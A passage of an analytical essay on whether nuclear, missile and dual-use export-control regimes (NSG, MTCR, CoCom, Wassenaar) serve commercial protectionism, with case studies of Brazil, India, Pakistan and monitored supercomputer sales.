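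South Africa's complaint is partly commercial. It mines uranium and wants to sell it enriched, and it declined to join an American-led partnership that would have distributed fuel to its members. Batool, of an Islamabad research institute, writes in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* that Pakistan remains cut off from much of the nuclear market despite its energy shortages and the IAEA's oversight of its civilian programme. She acknowledges that Pakistan's past illicit transfers still influence how some members see it.

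Article IV gives objections to the group's conditions weaker support than its most quoted phrases suggest. It protects peaceful uses that conform to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, but does not oblige any particular seller to supply any particular item. Article III also forbids suppliers to export nuclear items without safeguards. The treaty's parties, including the buyers, endorsed the group's requirement of full-scope safeguards at their 1995 conference, three years after the group adopted it. They have not given the group's limits on enrichment a comparable endorsement. If anything, they had leaned the other way in 2000, when they agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

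### West Germany's sale to Brazil

Suppliers distrusted one another as well. On 27 June 1975, during the London talks, West Germany signed an agreement to supply Brazil with reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Gall (1976) called it potentially the largest transfer of nuclear technology ever made to a developing country and warned that rivalry over reactor sales could speed up proliferation. The American company Westinghouse had sold Brazil its first power reactor, and when Washington objected to the new agreement, many West Germans suspected it of protecting American manufacturers.

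Archival evidence of commercial motives is clearest on the German side. *From Bonn with Love*, an archival study by Bandarra (2021), identifies three main West German interests in the deal: strengthening the governing coalition, boosting the nuclear industry and making a German enrichment process viable. Within the government, the economics and research ministries favoured a fuller transfer, while the Foreign Office wanted more restrictions because of the proliferation risk.

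The State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reported that press coverage had led the average Brazilian to suspect a different motive, that Washington wanted to keep Brazil dependent. The embassy attributed Brazil's choice to its energy needs, the attraction of an explosives option, hopes for a nuclear industry and its alleged doubts about American supplies of enriched uranium. It mentioned American companies only to predict that they would probably lose future business in Brazil, treating commercial loss as a result of the quarrel and not as a reason for it.

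The timing of American pressure also counts against the German suspicion. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, assured Brazil's foreign minister that he understood Brazil's nuclear needs, according to another State Department cable. The pressure became much heavier after Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977. In a text in the Wilson Center's archive, the Brazilian government complained that the new administration approached Bonn almost immediately and took the dispute to the press while delaying its replies to Brazil. Carter opposed reprocessing everywhere and ended American plans for civil reprocessing, at a cost to American companies. Moscow, which had no reason to care about Westinghouse's sales, also pressed Bonn.

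The United States could have feared a Brazilian bomb and also wanted its competitors to observe the restraint it had imposed on its own companies. According to Souza, in *Acordo Nuclear Brasil-Alemanha Federal de 1975*, Brazil and the United States were divided over the transfer of the complete fuel cycle, not over the reactors. A government trying to protect Westinghouse would have objected to the reactors. But the fuel technology made the German reactors more attractive, and an American company could not match the offer if its own government opposed such transfers. A common ban would have removed the German advantage. French officials described the 1975 London talks in similar terms, and were willing to harmonise the rules to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries caused by a desire to gain commercial advantage".

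### What the group says in its defence

The group has published an account of itself since 1997. In the latest version, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's members "state emphatically" that they aim to prevent proliferation and to facilitate peaceful trade. They add that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licences. They also say that few NPT parties have faced refusals, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards.

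The point about supply is fair, but suppliers could keep out a competitor without quotas by using the system that warns them all about a refused buyer. The claim about which buyers are refused would be a strong defence if outsiders could check it, but they can't because the denial notices are confidential.

The better argument against calling the group a cartel is its membership, which has grown from seven governments to 48, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa. Most members import nuclear goods and cannot supply all their own fuel, and they must give the same assurances as outsiders when they buy. Importers would have little reason to join a cartel that raised the price of what they buy. But they would have a reason to join if membership brought better access to technology, so the details of the enrichment rules matter more than the number of members.

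The group has also tried to explain itself to outsiders. It held seminars in Vienna in 1997 and New York in 1999, opened a website in 2002 and met African governments during its 2025 plenary in Cape Town. Reitmann (2023), in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, considers the suspicion of discriminatory motives mistaken and notes that EU governments rarely refuse exports. He nevertheless thinks the group has communicated badly and wants it to publish its agendas and the statements that governments make at plenaries. He says a handful of members have resisted earlier proposals for more openness. Seminars tell outsiders what the rules are, but these documents would give them some evidence of why governments wanted those rules.

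### India's exception and Pakistan's reactors

The 1992 condition barred reactor sales to India, which has nuclear weapons and would not open all its facilities to inspectors. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), Russia argued that a planned reactor sale was exempt because it came under a 1988 agreement with India. When the United States asked for evidence of a contract from that time, Russia provided none and went ahead with the sale. In 2001 it also shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station under a clause meant for safety emergencies, although 32 of the 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments.

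The United States then changed sides and in 2005 announced a nuclear agreement with India, which required an exception to the group's rules. American officials at first considered asking for criteria that India would have to meet, but the United States, France and Russia, all of which hoped to sell India nuclear equipment, insisted on an exception for India alone. Washington put pressure on reluctant governments, and in September 2008 the group agreed by consensus. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT, but it had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept IAEA inspection of the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

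Commercial interest was plainly one motive for giving India special treatment. India had forecast a tenfold expansion of its nuclear power by 2020, which proved unfounded, and suppliers' industries influenced their governments' positions. Westinghouse later negotiated the outlines of a deal for six reactors that may have been worth more than $20 billion. From 2006, some American participants acknowledged that the agreement was also meant to offset China's growing power. The most persistent critics of special treatment included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations. The members with the least to sell therefore wanted the strictest rule, the opposite of what one would expect if the rule existed to enrich sellers.

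China responded by helping Pakistan. When China joined the group in 2004, it said it would keep fuelling the two reactors it had sold Pakistan at Chashma, and it disclosed no plans for more. In 2010 it announced two further reactors there and claimed that an earlier agreement covered them. The guidelines exempt agreements that predate a member's entry, but China, like Russia before it, produced no contract. The United States objected formally, and the sales continued. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some participants at a workshop attended by officials of 30 member governments saw little point in negotiating over a small amount of trade. Construction of Pakistan's first two reactors of a newer Chinese model began in 2015 and 2016. China's state nuclear company wanted a record as an exporter, and Beijing also wanted Pakistan's help with port access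 and trade routes.

Both cases look like the game between two suppliers, in which each does better by selling, regardless of what the other does. Russia and China disregarded the common position. The United States showed more respect for procedure by getting the position changed, but this did more damage to the principle. The rule held best when the buyer was neither a large market nor a valuable ally.

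### Reactors and enrichment plants

Foreclosure explains little about the controls on reactor exports. The main condition is inspection, which a buyer can accept without giving up its own industry. The states that could not meet it, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, were feared as nuclear powers, and none was a serious rival in selling reactors. Suppliers loosened the rules for customers, as they would under foreclosure, but only because they were eager for sales that a foreclosure strategy would have required them to refuse.

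The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and China has blocked India's admission since 2016, arguing that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* suggests that China may also be motivated by India's ambition to compete as an exporter of nuclear equipment. Strategic rivalry is the more obvious motive, however, and by 2017 India had announced no concrete plans to export reactors.

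It is much harder to judge whether the rules on enrichment exports are protectionist. The danger is real, and the stricter rules followed the exposure of a network that had spread the technology. They also exclude India, because they require buyers to be parties to the NPT. So three years after the group had allowed India to buy reactors, it closed the market for enrichment plants to it. A cartel of fuel sellers might have sold reactors while withholding the means to make their fuel, but the arithmetic of enrichment shows that a government worried only about bombs would do the same.

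Critics have a stronger case on the treatment of friendly states. Bush's original proposal distinguished buyers by whether they already had a plant, not by whether they could be trusted. The final criteria are better, but the black-box condition applies even to countries that meet all of them. Pretorius reports that Canada, Spain and Switzerland worried that it would stop their industries from importing or sharing centrifuge technology that they could improve over time. None of the three was a likely proliferator. The defence is that designs can leak from trusted countries, as Khan's theft from Urenco proved. But the same risk applies to the existing holders, which are still allowed to share their know-how.

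The guidelines encourage buyers to use the international fuel market, where several sellers compete, and to consider multinational plants instead of enriching uranium themselves. These options are better than depending on one supplier. But the United States had withdrawn from its arrangement to fuel Tarapur, and Brazil had cited doubts about American uranium when it turned to West Germany. Given that history, a buyer could want its own enrichment plant to secure its fuel supply rather than to build a bomb.

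Fear of proliferation explains why the enrichment rules exist, but some of their details favour countries that already enrich uranium. The clearest example is the provision for joint enterprises, which lets partners share the knowledge to make centrifuges if they all agree. Whether a trusted country may learn to build centrifuges therefore depends partly on whether the companies and governments that already build them will accept it as a partner.

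## Missile controls and the market for space launches

The best-known claim that a supplier regime served the interests of commercial sellers is the Indian complaint about rocket engines. In 1991 India agreed to buy rocket stages from the Soviet Union, and the knowledge needed to build more. The United States imposed sanctions, and India received the stages but not the knowledge.

### The 300 km and 500 kg line

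*The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) traces the regime, known as the MTCR, to secret talks that the G7 governments began in 1983. Its main threshold is a rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The regime at first covered only missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, and a simple warhead weighs about 500 kg.

Category I covers complete systems above that line, including satellite launchers and research rockets, as well as the factories that make them and their main parts, such as stages, engines and guidance systems. Under the MTCR's guidelines, each government applies "a strong presumption to deny" such sales, whatever their purpose. A government may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about use and resale, but it may never authorise the transfer of Category I production facilities. Category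 II covers smaller missiles and many dual-use parts and materials, over which governments have more discretion. As in nuclear trade, members tell one another about their denials, which NTI says is meant to prevent any member from gaining a commercial advantage.

The guidelines also state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programmes could not contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. A satellite launcher can hardly meet this condition, since its technology is, according to the MTCR, "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) confirms that members have no general exception for sales to space programmes.

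The regime has no penalties, but the United States enacted some of its own in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the president must punish foreigners who knowingly trade in listed technology that helps a country outside the regime to make missiles. In 1992 the State Department's deputy spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the law covered exports from one non-member to another. Neither the Soviet Union nor India was a member, so the law enforced guidelines that neither had accepted. By Boucher's description, it would not have applied to a French company that sold India the same engine with its government's permission.

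### Why a launcher resembles a missile

A satellite launcher and a long-range ballistic missile both burn their fuel within minutes, drop empty stages on the way up and need accurate steering. The first stage of India's Agni missile, tested in 1989, came from the country's SLV-3 satellite launcher. A launcher has to reach nearly 8 km a second to put a satellite into low orbit, while an intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km a second and falls back to earth. The missile also needs a warhead casing that survives re-entry, and its crew must be able to fire it at short notice, whereas a launch team can spend days preparing.

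Space launches and missiles can also share funding. *What Does the United States' MTCR Policy Reform Mean for India's Space* (Bhandari, 2023) describes how people worried about proliferation feared that Brazil would recover the cost of developing missiles by selling cheap satellite launches, and recommended that the United States and others not help its launch programme. If launch sales pay for missiles, an official with purely military worries will want the same restrictions as a rival launch company.

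### India's search for an engine

India wanted to launch its own two-tonne communications satellites into geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The rocket it was designing in the 1980s could send only about one tonne toward that orbit. The simplest improvement was a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and produces more thrust per kilogram of propellant than stages using other liquid fuels.

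According to a 2014 retrospective in the Indian magazine Frontline, which draws partly on a book by two former officials of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), ISRO began studying cryogenic engines in 1971 but soon dropped the work. In the late 1980s it estimated that developing an engine would take about 15 years from scratch, or six with imported technology. Japan apparently refused to share its engine, and negotiations over an American one failed. France offered its HM-7 for 10 billion rupees, which the Indian finance ministry considered too much.

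Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, asked for less than a quarter of the French price. In January 1991 it signed a contract for 2.35 billion rupees that covered two flight-ready stages, the technology to make them and an option on three more. Frontline values the contract at $128 million at 1991 exchange rates, while reports from the time mention $200 million and $350 million. According to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, an ISRO scientist named Chandrasekhar accused Washington of hypocrisy during the dispute. He said that the American company General Dynamics had offered the same kind of technology for more than twice the $200 million that he said the Russians were charging. General Dynamics would have needed an export licence to supply it.

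The contract was mainly about manufacturing. PTI quoted U.R. Rao, then chairman of India's space commission, as saying that Russia would build two engines and ISRO would build the rest. The Soviet engine was also far above the regime's Category I threshold, a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. It produced about 74 kilonewtons of thrust and would have passed the threshold after 15 seconds. Frontline puts its total impulse at about 50 times the threshold. According to the Indian magazine The Week, S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later recalled that colleagues would not listen when he warned them that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist them.

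### The sanctions and the settlement

On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two-year bans on licensed exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO, imports from them and government contracts with them. According to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), all the regime's members had judged the contract inconsistent with the guidelines and had urged the parties to abandon it. Washington offered to consider lifting the sanctions if they did. Scherr's *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (1992), written for the US government's information agency, reported that an American official did not know whether any other member would also impose sanctions.

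Russia had inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up. On 16 July 1993 it told India that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology or the production equipment, invoking the contract's clause on events beyond a party's control. On 2 September, Russia and the United States signed an agreement that let Russian rockets compete for commercial satellite launches. Russia also received several hundred million dollars for work on the International Space Station. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1995 that access to the launch market was one of Russia's most important motives for agreeing to follow the missile guidelines.

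India accepted a revised contract for seven stages and two mock-ups, without the technology. However, The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian scientists had claimed Russian experts had already given them drawings of the engine. Russia then asked for payment in dollars, which roughly doubled the price to $202 million, according to Flight International.

India's government also put 3.35 billion rupees into developing its own cryogenic stage, which it expected to test by the end of 1998, The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported. The work took much longer. India flew its new rocket with a Russian stage in 2001, and four of the first six flights with Russian stages failed, two of them because of the Russian stage. The first Indian-built stage failed in April 2010, and the next one succeeded on 5 January 2014. Sanctions explain only part of the delay. Indian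 officials recall that in the mid-1970s ISRO turned down a French company's offer of its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees.

### Who would have lost business

India had no commercial launch business to lose in 1992. The European rocket Ariane had dominated the market, and the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics Lands Key Job* describes how American companies began selling launches in 1987, after President Reagan had taken most commercial satellites off the space shuttle. ISRO hoped to sell launches too by 2000. One of its scientists, cited in India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance*, thought a single foreign order to build and launch a satellite would be worth $100 million.

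The strongest testimony for a commercial motive comes from Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space negotiators in Washington. He told a parliamentary hearing that cancelling the technology transfer would remove a potential competitor to both Russia and the United States. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), he expected about $600 million from cooperation with the Americans, against $350 million from India. He was defending an unpopular decision and had good reason to present it as profitable, so his remark is better evidence of Russia's motives than of America's. The same article quotes a Moscow newspaper that blamed an American aerospace lobby afraid of losing jobs. American launch companies did lobby against cheap foreign rockets in this period, and General Dynamics and Martin Marietta opposed export licences for American satellites that were to be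 launched on Chinese rockets. A similar record of lobbying against the Indian contract would be much better evidence than the newspaper's guess.

The settlement makes little sense as a way to protect American launch companies from India. By the end of 1994 Lockheed's joint venture with two Russian firms had won 15 contracts or options worth more than $1 billion, or about $67 million each. At that price, the eight launches to high orbit that the 1993 agreement allowed Russia would bring in more than half a billion dollars. Washington therefore let in a proven competitor immediately to stop one that hoped for its first orders around 2000. American rocket makers disliked the competition, and by 1994 they and Ariane's operator opposed any increase in Russia's share, while Lockheed, which now sold Russian launches, wanted a larger one.

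Washington also had an easier way to keep customers from using an Indian rocket. American-built satellites needed export licences to fly on foreign launchers, so the US government could have refused those licences without interfering in the engine sale.

When the United States protected its launch companies, it did so openly. The *Agreement Regarding International Trade in Commercial Space Launch Services* (1993), between the United States and Russia, limited Russia to launching eight main satellites by the end of 2000, besides one already arranged, and to two such launches in any twelve months. If a Russian bid was more than 7.5% below the lowest Western one, the two governments had to consult. The OTA said these limits were an attempt to protect American companies from subsidised Russian competition. Like a cartel, the agreement restricted both price and quantity. The published text does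 not mention India. In 1996 Washington raised the quota to 15 and the price margin to 15%.

People from the space industry told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that the US government used export licensing to pursue both its launch-trade policy and its missile policy. The government withheld approvals until it got the agreements it wanted, as it did with Boeing's plan to market a Ukrainian rocket.

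### Whether a hydrogen stage makes a missile

In 1993, 60 scientists, many of them American, argued that India could not benefit militarily from the engine. Liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C, so a crew cannot leave a missile fuelled and ready. The scientists also said that fuelling takes up to three months, which is hard to believe, because launch crews fill such stages in hours. But they were right that no country had ever put a liquid-hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile. Some early intercontinental missiles, such as the American Atlas, burned liquid oxygen with kerosene, but their owners soon replaced them with missiles that could stay fuelled.

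American officials based their case on the type of technology rather than on this particular engine. Boucher said that the technology was much the same whatever its purpose, so governments had to "draw the line on the basis of technology involved". According to Frontline, which cites an OTA report, the Americans worried less about the engines than about military uses of the know-how. Learning to join and separate rocket stages, for example, would help anyone building a long-range missile. The settlement fits this account. Washington tolerated the sale of seven complete stages, although stages are also Category I items, and opposed only the transfer of the ability to make them. But a launch company afraid of Indian competition could have accepted the same compromise, since seven stages would not sustain a business for long.

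The scientists' argument therefore leaves the main American worry unanswered. A better objection to the denial is that India already had knowledge more useful for building missiles. France had transferred its Viking engine technology in the 1970s, and Viking's propellants can be stored at ordinary temperatures, as a missile's must be. India also made large solid-fuel motors. In April 2012, nearly two years before its own cryogenic engine worked, it tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 km. The denial delayed the satellite launcher but apparently not the missile. Officials could have known about the French engine in 1992, though not how the missile program would turn out.

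Overcaution explains much of this. The total-impulse rule ignores whether an engine's fuel suits a weapon, so it covers hydrogen engines along with more dangerous ones. A rule based on purpose would have relied on India's assurances, and India had recently built a missile using a stage from a civilian launcher.

### India's entry and the American reinterpretations

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016. Chaurasiya (2024) links its pursuit of membership to the nuclear agreement with the United States, which had recognised India as a responsible nuclear state. India's cryogenic engine had already flown by 2016, so keeping the country out could achieve little more. The Wire noted that NASA and ISRO chose the once-blocked Indian rocket to launch a joint satellite.

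The United States loosened its own reading of the guidelines without waiting for the other members to agree. In 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as Category II items, which lifted the presumption of denial for their export. Brockmann and colleagues report that this step renewed controversy about the regime's legitimacy. In September 2025 the United States went further and announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft.

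In 2023 the United States began to review satellite exports to members case by case instead of presuming denial. Bhandari says the reform was meant to support American businesses that had lost sales. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended case-by-case review to launcher technology for selected partners. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, welcomed this partly because it would strengthen the American defence industry and support its jobs. They did not say which countries would qualify, because the government had not published a list.

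### The five indicators applied to missiles

Some of the rules these reforms replaced are better evidence of favouritism than the Glavkosmos case. For years the United States declined to encourage launch programmes begun after 1987, even in countries that belonged to the regime. It also applied the presumption of denial to satellites that would fly on those programmes' rockets. Breaking Defense (2025) and Bhandari report that the exempt countries were the regime's other six founders and, from 2005, India. A rule based on a cutoff year exempts established launch programmes and limits newcomers, whatever their record on weapons. The rule might have helped American launch companies by leaving customers fewer rockets to choose from. But it hurt American satellite makers, and Wilson and Swope say no other country read the guidelines so strictly.

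Who was refused also counts against a simple security explanation. India had exploded a nuclear device and was developing missiles, so refusing it could reflect either security fears or an attempt to keep a competitor out of the market. Wilson and Swope say that American officials also refused missile-related technology to close allies without weapons of mass destruction programmes, and that this encouraged South Korea and others to rely on Russian suppliers. Losing an ally's orders to Russia helped neither American security nor American sellers, which again suggests that officials were too cautious.

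The regime's coverage only partly reflects danger, since it includes research rockets but excludes crewed aircraft, even though a fighter-bomber can deliver a nuclear weapon. Several founding members exported fighters, which suggests that commerce influenced the list, but the exemption did not deny any buyer access to aircraft.

When Washington relaxed its rules, it often did so to help its own exporters, which does not shut rivals out of the market. The January 2025 policy kept one old restriction. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, it rules out exporting complete production facilities that would let a buyer make a Category I system independently. That restriction would suit established producers as well as a government worried about missile proliferation.

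The French offer was the most suspicious in the Glavkosmos story. Frontline reports that France, a founding member of the regime, apparently attached restrictions on ISRO's use of the French engine for commercial launches. This is an Indian recollection and the exact terms are not public. If it is accurate, France was willing to transfer the technology that the regime treated as most dangerous, provided India did not compete with Ariane, a condition that would do nothing to prevent India from building missiles.

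Russia and India have since returned to the subject of their 1991 contract. In December 2025 the head of the Russian space agency said he was discussing selling rocket engines to India and producing them there, according to The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025). He gave no timetable and mentioned no contract. Both countries now belong to the regime, but its guidelines on transferring Category I production facilities make no exception for members.

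## The Wassenaar Arrangement, its Cold War predecessor and monitored supercomputers

Russia, India and the United States belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose export control lists include many goods that ordinary industries buy, from machine tools to computers. Members tell one another when they refuse an export, but they have never promised to consult before filling an order that another member turned down. In CoCom, the Cold War committee it replaced, a single government could block an ally's sale, and several members suspected Washington of abusing that power.

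### CoCom's lists and vetoes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, grew out of a 1949 plan by the United States, Britain and France to coordinate an embargo against the Soviet Union. It operated without a founding treaty from 1950 until 31 March 1994, and came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, about 30 people ran its secretariat from an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

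CoCom's members kept three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. If a company wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, its government had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block. The members also had to agree unanimously to take an item off a list. The government that wanted the strictest controls, normally the American one, therefore usually got its way.

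European and Japanese exporters complained that Washington used this power for commercial advantage. American officials could delay a European sale for months while they reviewed it, and a rival might win the customer in the meantime. The United States also required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting goods with American components, so a British or German firm had to tell a foreign government who its customers were. By the late 1970s, the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member, which its allies saw as a double standard.

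The disputes of the 1980s give the complaint only partial support. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, a year after it had lifted the American embargo on grain sales to Moscow. European governments saw that American farmers were keeping their Soviet customers while European engineers lost theirs. But American manufacturers lost business too. When Washington stopped Caterpillar from selling pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union, its Japanese competitor Komatsu took the order. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States also refused until 1989 to approve exceptions for the Soviet Union, including those its own companies wanted.

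Japan's main grievance was the American treatment of Toshiba. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke the CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which American officials said helped it make quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio, a product unrelated to the violation, outside the Capitol. The next year Congress barred the subsidiary's products from the United States for three years. The violation was real and the military harm plausible, but many of the politicians who denounced Toshiba were also angry about Japan's trade surplus.

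### What Wassenaar changed

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the CoCom members negotiated a successor and invited their former adversaries to join. Thirty-three countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes the main change as a move away from targeting a group of adversaries. Members now try to prevent build-ups of weapons and technology that would destabilise a region, whoever the buyer is.

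Members also gave up the power to stop one another's sales. They report their refusals, with more detail for sensitive items than for basic ones, but the others do not have to refuse the same sale. If a member approves a sensitive sale that is essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it has to tell the others within 60 days of the approval.

| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group (dual-use goods) | Wassenaar Arrangement |
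|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a sale | Any member | Only the exporter's government | Only the exporter's government |
| What a government must do before filling an order that another member refused | Obtain everyone's consent | Consult the member that refused | Nothing, though it must report sensitive sales afterwards |
| How members change the lists | Unanimously | Unanimously | Unanimously |

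Wassenaar members must still agree unanimously to change their lists, so a single government can block a new control. According to NTI, they could not agree on controls for quantum computing, so individual governments adopted their own. A member can no longer use its veto to delay a competitor's sale, but it can still block a new rule that would restrict its own exporters.

The Wassenaar Arrangement says that it "does not impede bona fide civil transactions" and is not directed against any state. It is open to any country that makes arms or industrial equipment, has effective export controls and follows the non-proliferation treaties. Countries that only buy such goods cannot join, so they have no say in its control lists. The members also set up consultations on arms sales to tense regions, which NTI says are meant to make competing suppliers less suspicious that restrictions are protectionist.

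### Whether a body without a veto can restrict supply

A pact of suppliers needs a way to stop its members from selling, and the Wassenaar Arrangement seems to lack one. It might even encourage sales, because when a member reports refusing a sale, every competitor learns that the customer is looking for a supplier.

Cartels can survive without binding rules, however, if their members can see who cheats. In the earlier example of two suppliers, a company that broke a joint refusal gained 5.8, and if both offered to sell, each could expect to lose 14.2. Suppose a similar order arrives every year from a different buyer. If one company breaks the pact, and the other finds out and competes for every later order, each loses 14.2 a year on average from the following year. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth 142 today, against a one-time gain of 5.8. Even if such orders came only once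 a decade, the later losses would be worth 8.9 today, still more than the gain. Reports of sales that undercut a refusal reveal who cheated, so Wassenaar's lack of a veto does not by itself disprove the cartel charge.

A stronger argument against it is that the members are not the only suppliers. Wassenaar's 42 members do not include China, which can supply many of the listed goods, and members gain nothing by refusing an order that an outsider will fill. They have also loosened the lists as technology spread. They relaxed controls on machine tools in 2012 and on digital computers in 2013, according to NTI.

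Sellers have fought some controls as well. In 2013 the members added intrusion software, which is used to break into computers, to the control list. American security companies protested that the wording would also cover the tools they used to find and repair weaknesses, and in 2016 the US government agreed to renegotiate it. If these companies had profited from the list as a cartel, they would have had little reason to want it shortened. A suppliers' pact would work best for a product that only two or three countries could make and that buyers could not easily replace, such as supercomputers in the 1980s.

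### How suppliers monitored supercomputers

Weather services used supercomputers, the most powerful computers of their day, to model the atmosphere, and weapons laboratories used them to simulate nuclear explosions. American and Japanese companies made nearly all of them, and the two governments coordinated their export controls in a separate agreement outside CoCom. When the governments did not fully trust a buyer, they could approve the sale with a security plan, a set of conditions on how the customer would use the machine. This was less restrictive than refusing the sale, and it is the closest historical precedent for workload screening.

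Before a supercomputer left the factory, the buyer declared who would use it and for what, and the exporter's government decided which conditions to impose. In the mid-1990s, American regulations gave officials a long list to choose from. They could limit the customer to approved kinds of work, require written permission from the US government for any new user or use, and restrict the seller to shipping only the software that the approved work required. They could also prohibit connections to outside networks and terminals, so that nobody could submit a job from another building without going through the operators.

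The computer centre kept logs of the supercomputer's use. For the most sensitive sales, the seller stationed staff at the site to guard the machine around the clock and check that the jobs matched the declared purpose. The customer also had to admit inspectors and show them the logs and programs. Japan agreed to impose comparable safeguards on its exports, because buyers who disliked American monitors could otherwise have bought from a Japanese company.

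Cheating was possible at each stage. A user could give a program a misleading name, and a simulation of one fluid can look much like a simulation of another. American officials who visited exported computers in the 1990s could confirm that a machine was still where it should be, but found it much harder to establish what it had calculated. Resident staff could do better because they saw the ordinary work every day and would notice a change. They also had far less computation to monitor than they would today. One processor of a Cray X-MP, a leading American supercomputer of the 1980s, performed at most about 235 million operations a second, so a modern AI chip could match a year of its work in about seven seconds.

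The conditions also had commercial effects, because the monitors worked for the seller and could see the customer's programs. A weather service had few trade secrets, but an aircraft manufacturer would have been showing its design methods to a foreign company's employees. Customers also needed permission to add a new use. Even an official with no protectionist motive might take months to decide whether a weather centre could model ocean currents, leaving the machine partly idle.

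### The case for ending the plans

A plan of this kind works only while suppliers can keep track of the machines. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) tested three premises behind the controls. The first was that some important security problems required such computers, or could be solved only badly without them. The second was that some countries that worried the United States were capable of working on those problems. The third was that the computers had features that made them controllable. The third premise was easy to satisfy in the 1980s, because supercomputers were huge, expensive and few, and their owners depended on the manufacturer for maintenance.

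By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were building powerful computers from large numbers of ordinary microprocessors, and customers could buy a small one and add processors later. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. Governments cannot post guards at every office computer that might become part of such a cluster.

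Governments measured computer performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that governments could no longer effectively control exports of some computers, and tried to identify the threshold. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the study concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual, damage the credibility of export controls and burden a vital part of the computer industry. From January 1996, most civilian buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an American licence.

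GAO objected in 1998 that the study lacked evidence that these machines were uncontrollable, and that it had not examined what countries of concern could do with them. The second objection matters because a control that fails to stop a purchase may still delay it. The study's authors defended their work, and the US Senate printed part of the exchange in a hearing record. One sale in this period showed the danger of relying on sellers to know their customers. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its first nuclear weapons, and paid $8.5 million. Researchers from the two sides had been discussing the controls for years. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) had the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16 among its authors.

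American computer makers wanted the threshold raised, and President Clinton had courted them since his 1992 campaign. Commercial interests therefore influenced the decision, but they pushed towards more sales rather than foreclosure.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked for a Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, on which its farmers depend. Washington hesitated because India had conducted a nuclear test and refused to join the NPT. It also feared that the Soviet Union, which sold India most of its weapons, might gain access to the machine. In 1987 the United States refused the X-MP/24 but offered the smaller X-MP/14 for a weather centre in New Delhi, under a security plan, and India accepted.

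In Cray's model numbers, the first digit gave the number of processors and the second gave the memory in millions of words. The X-MP/14 therefore had half as many processors as the machine India had asked for, but the same memory. A weapons program that fit on the larger computer would also fit on the smaller one, but could take up to twice as long to run. The second processor added no danger if the monitors could recognise such a program, and refusing it would at best have doubled the running time if they could not. Officials may reasonably have wanted a margin of safety in case the monitors failed, but the refusal left the Indian weather service with less computing power for every forecast.

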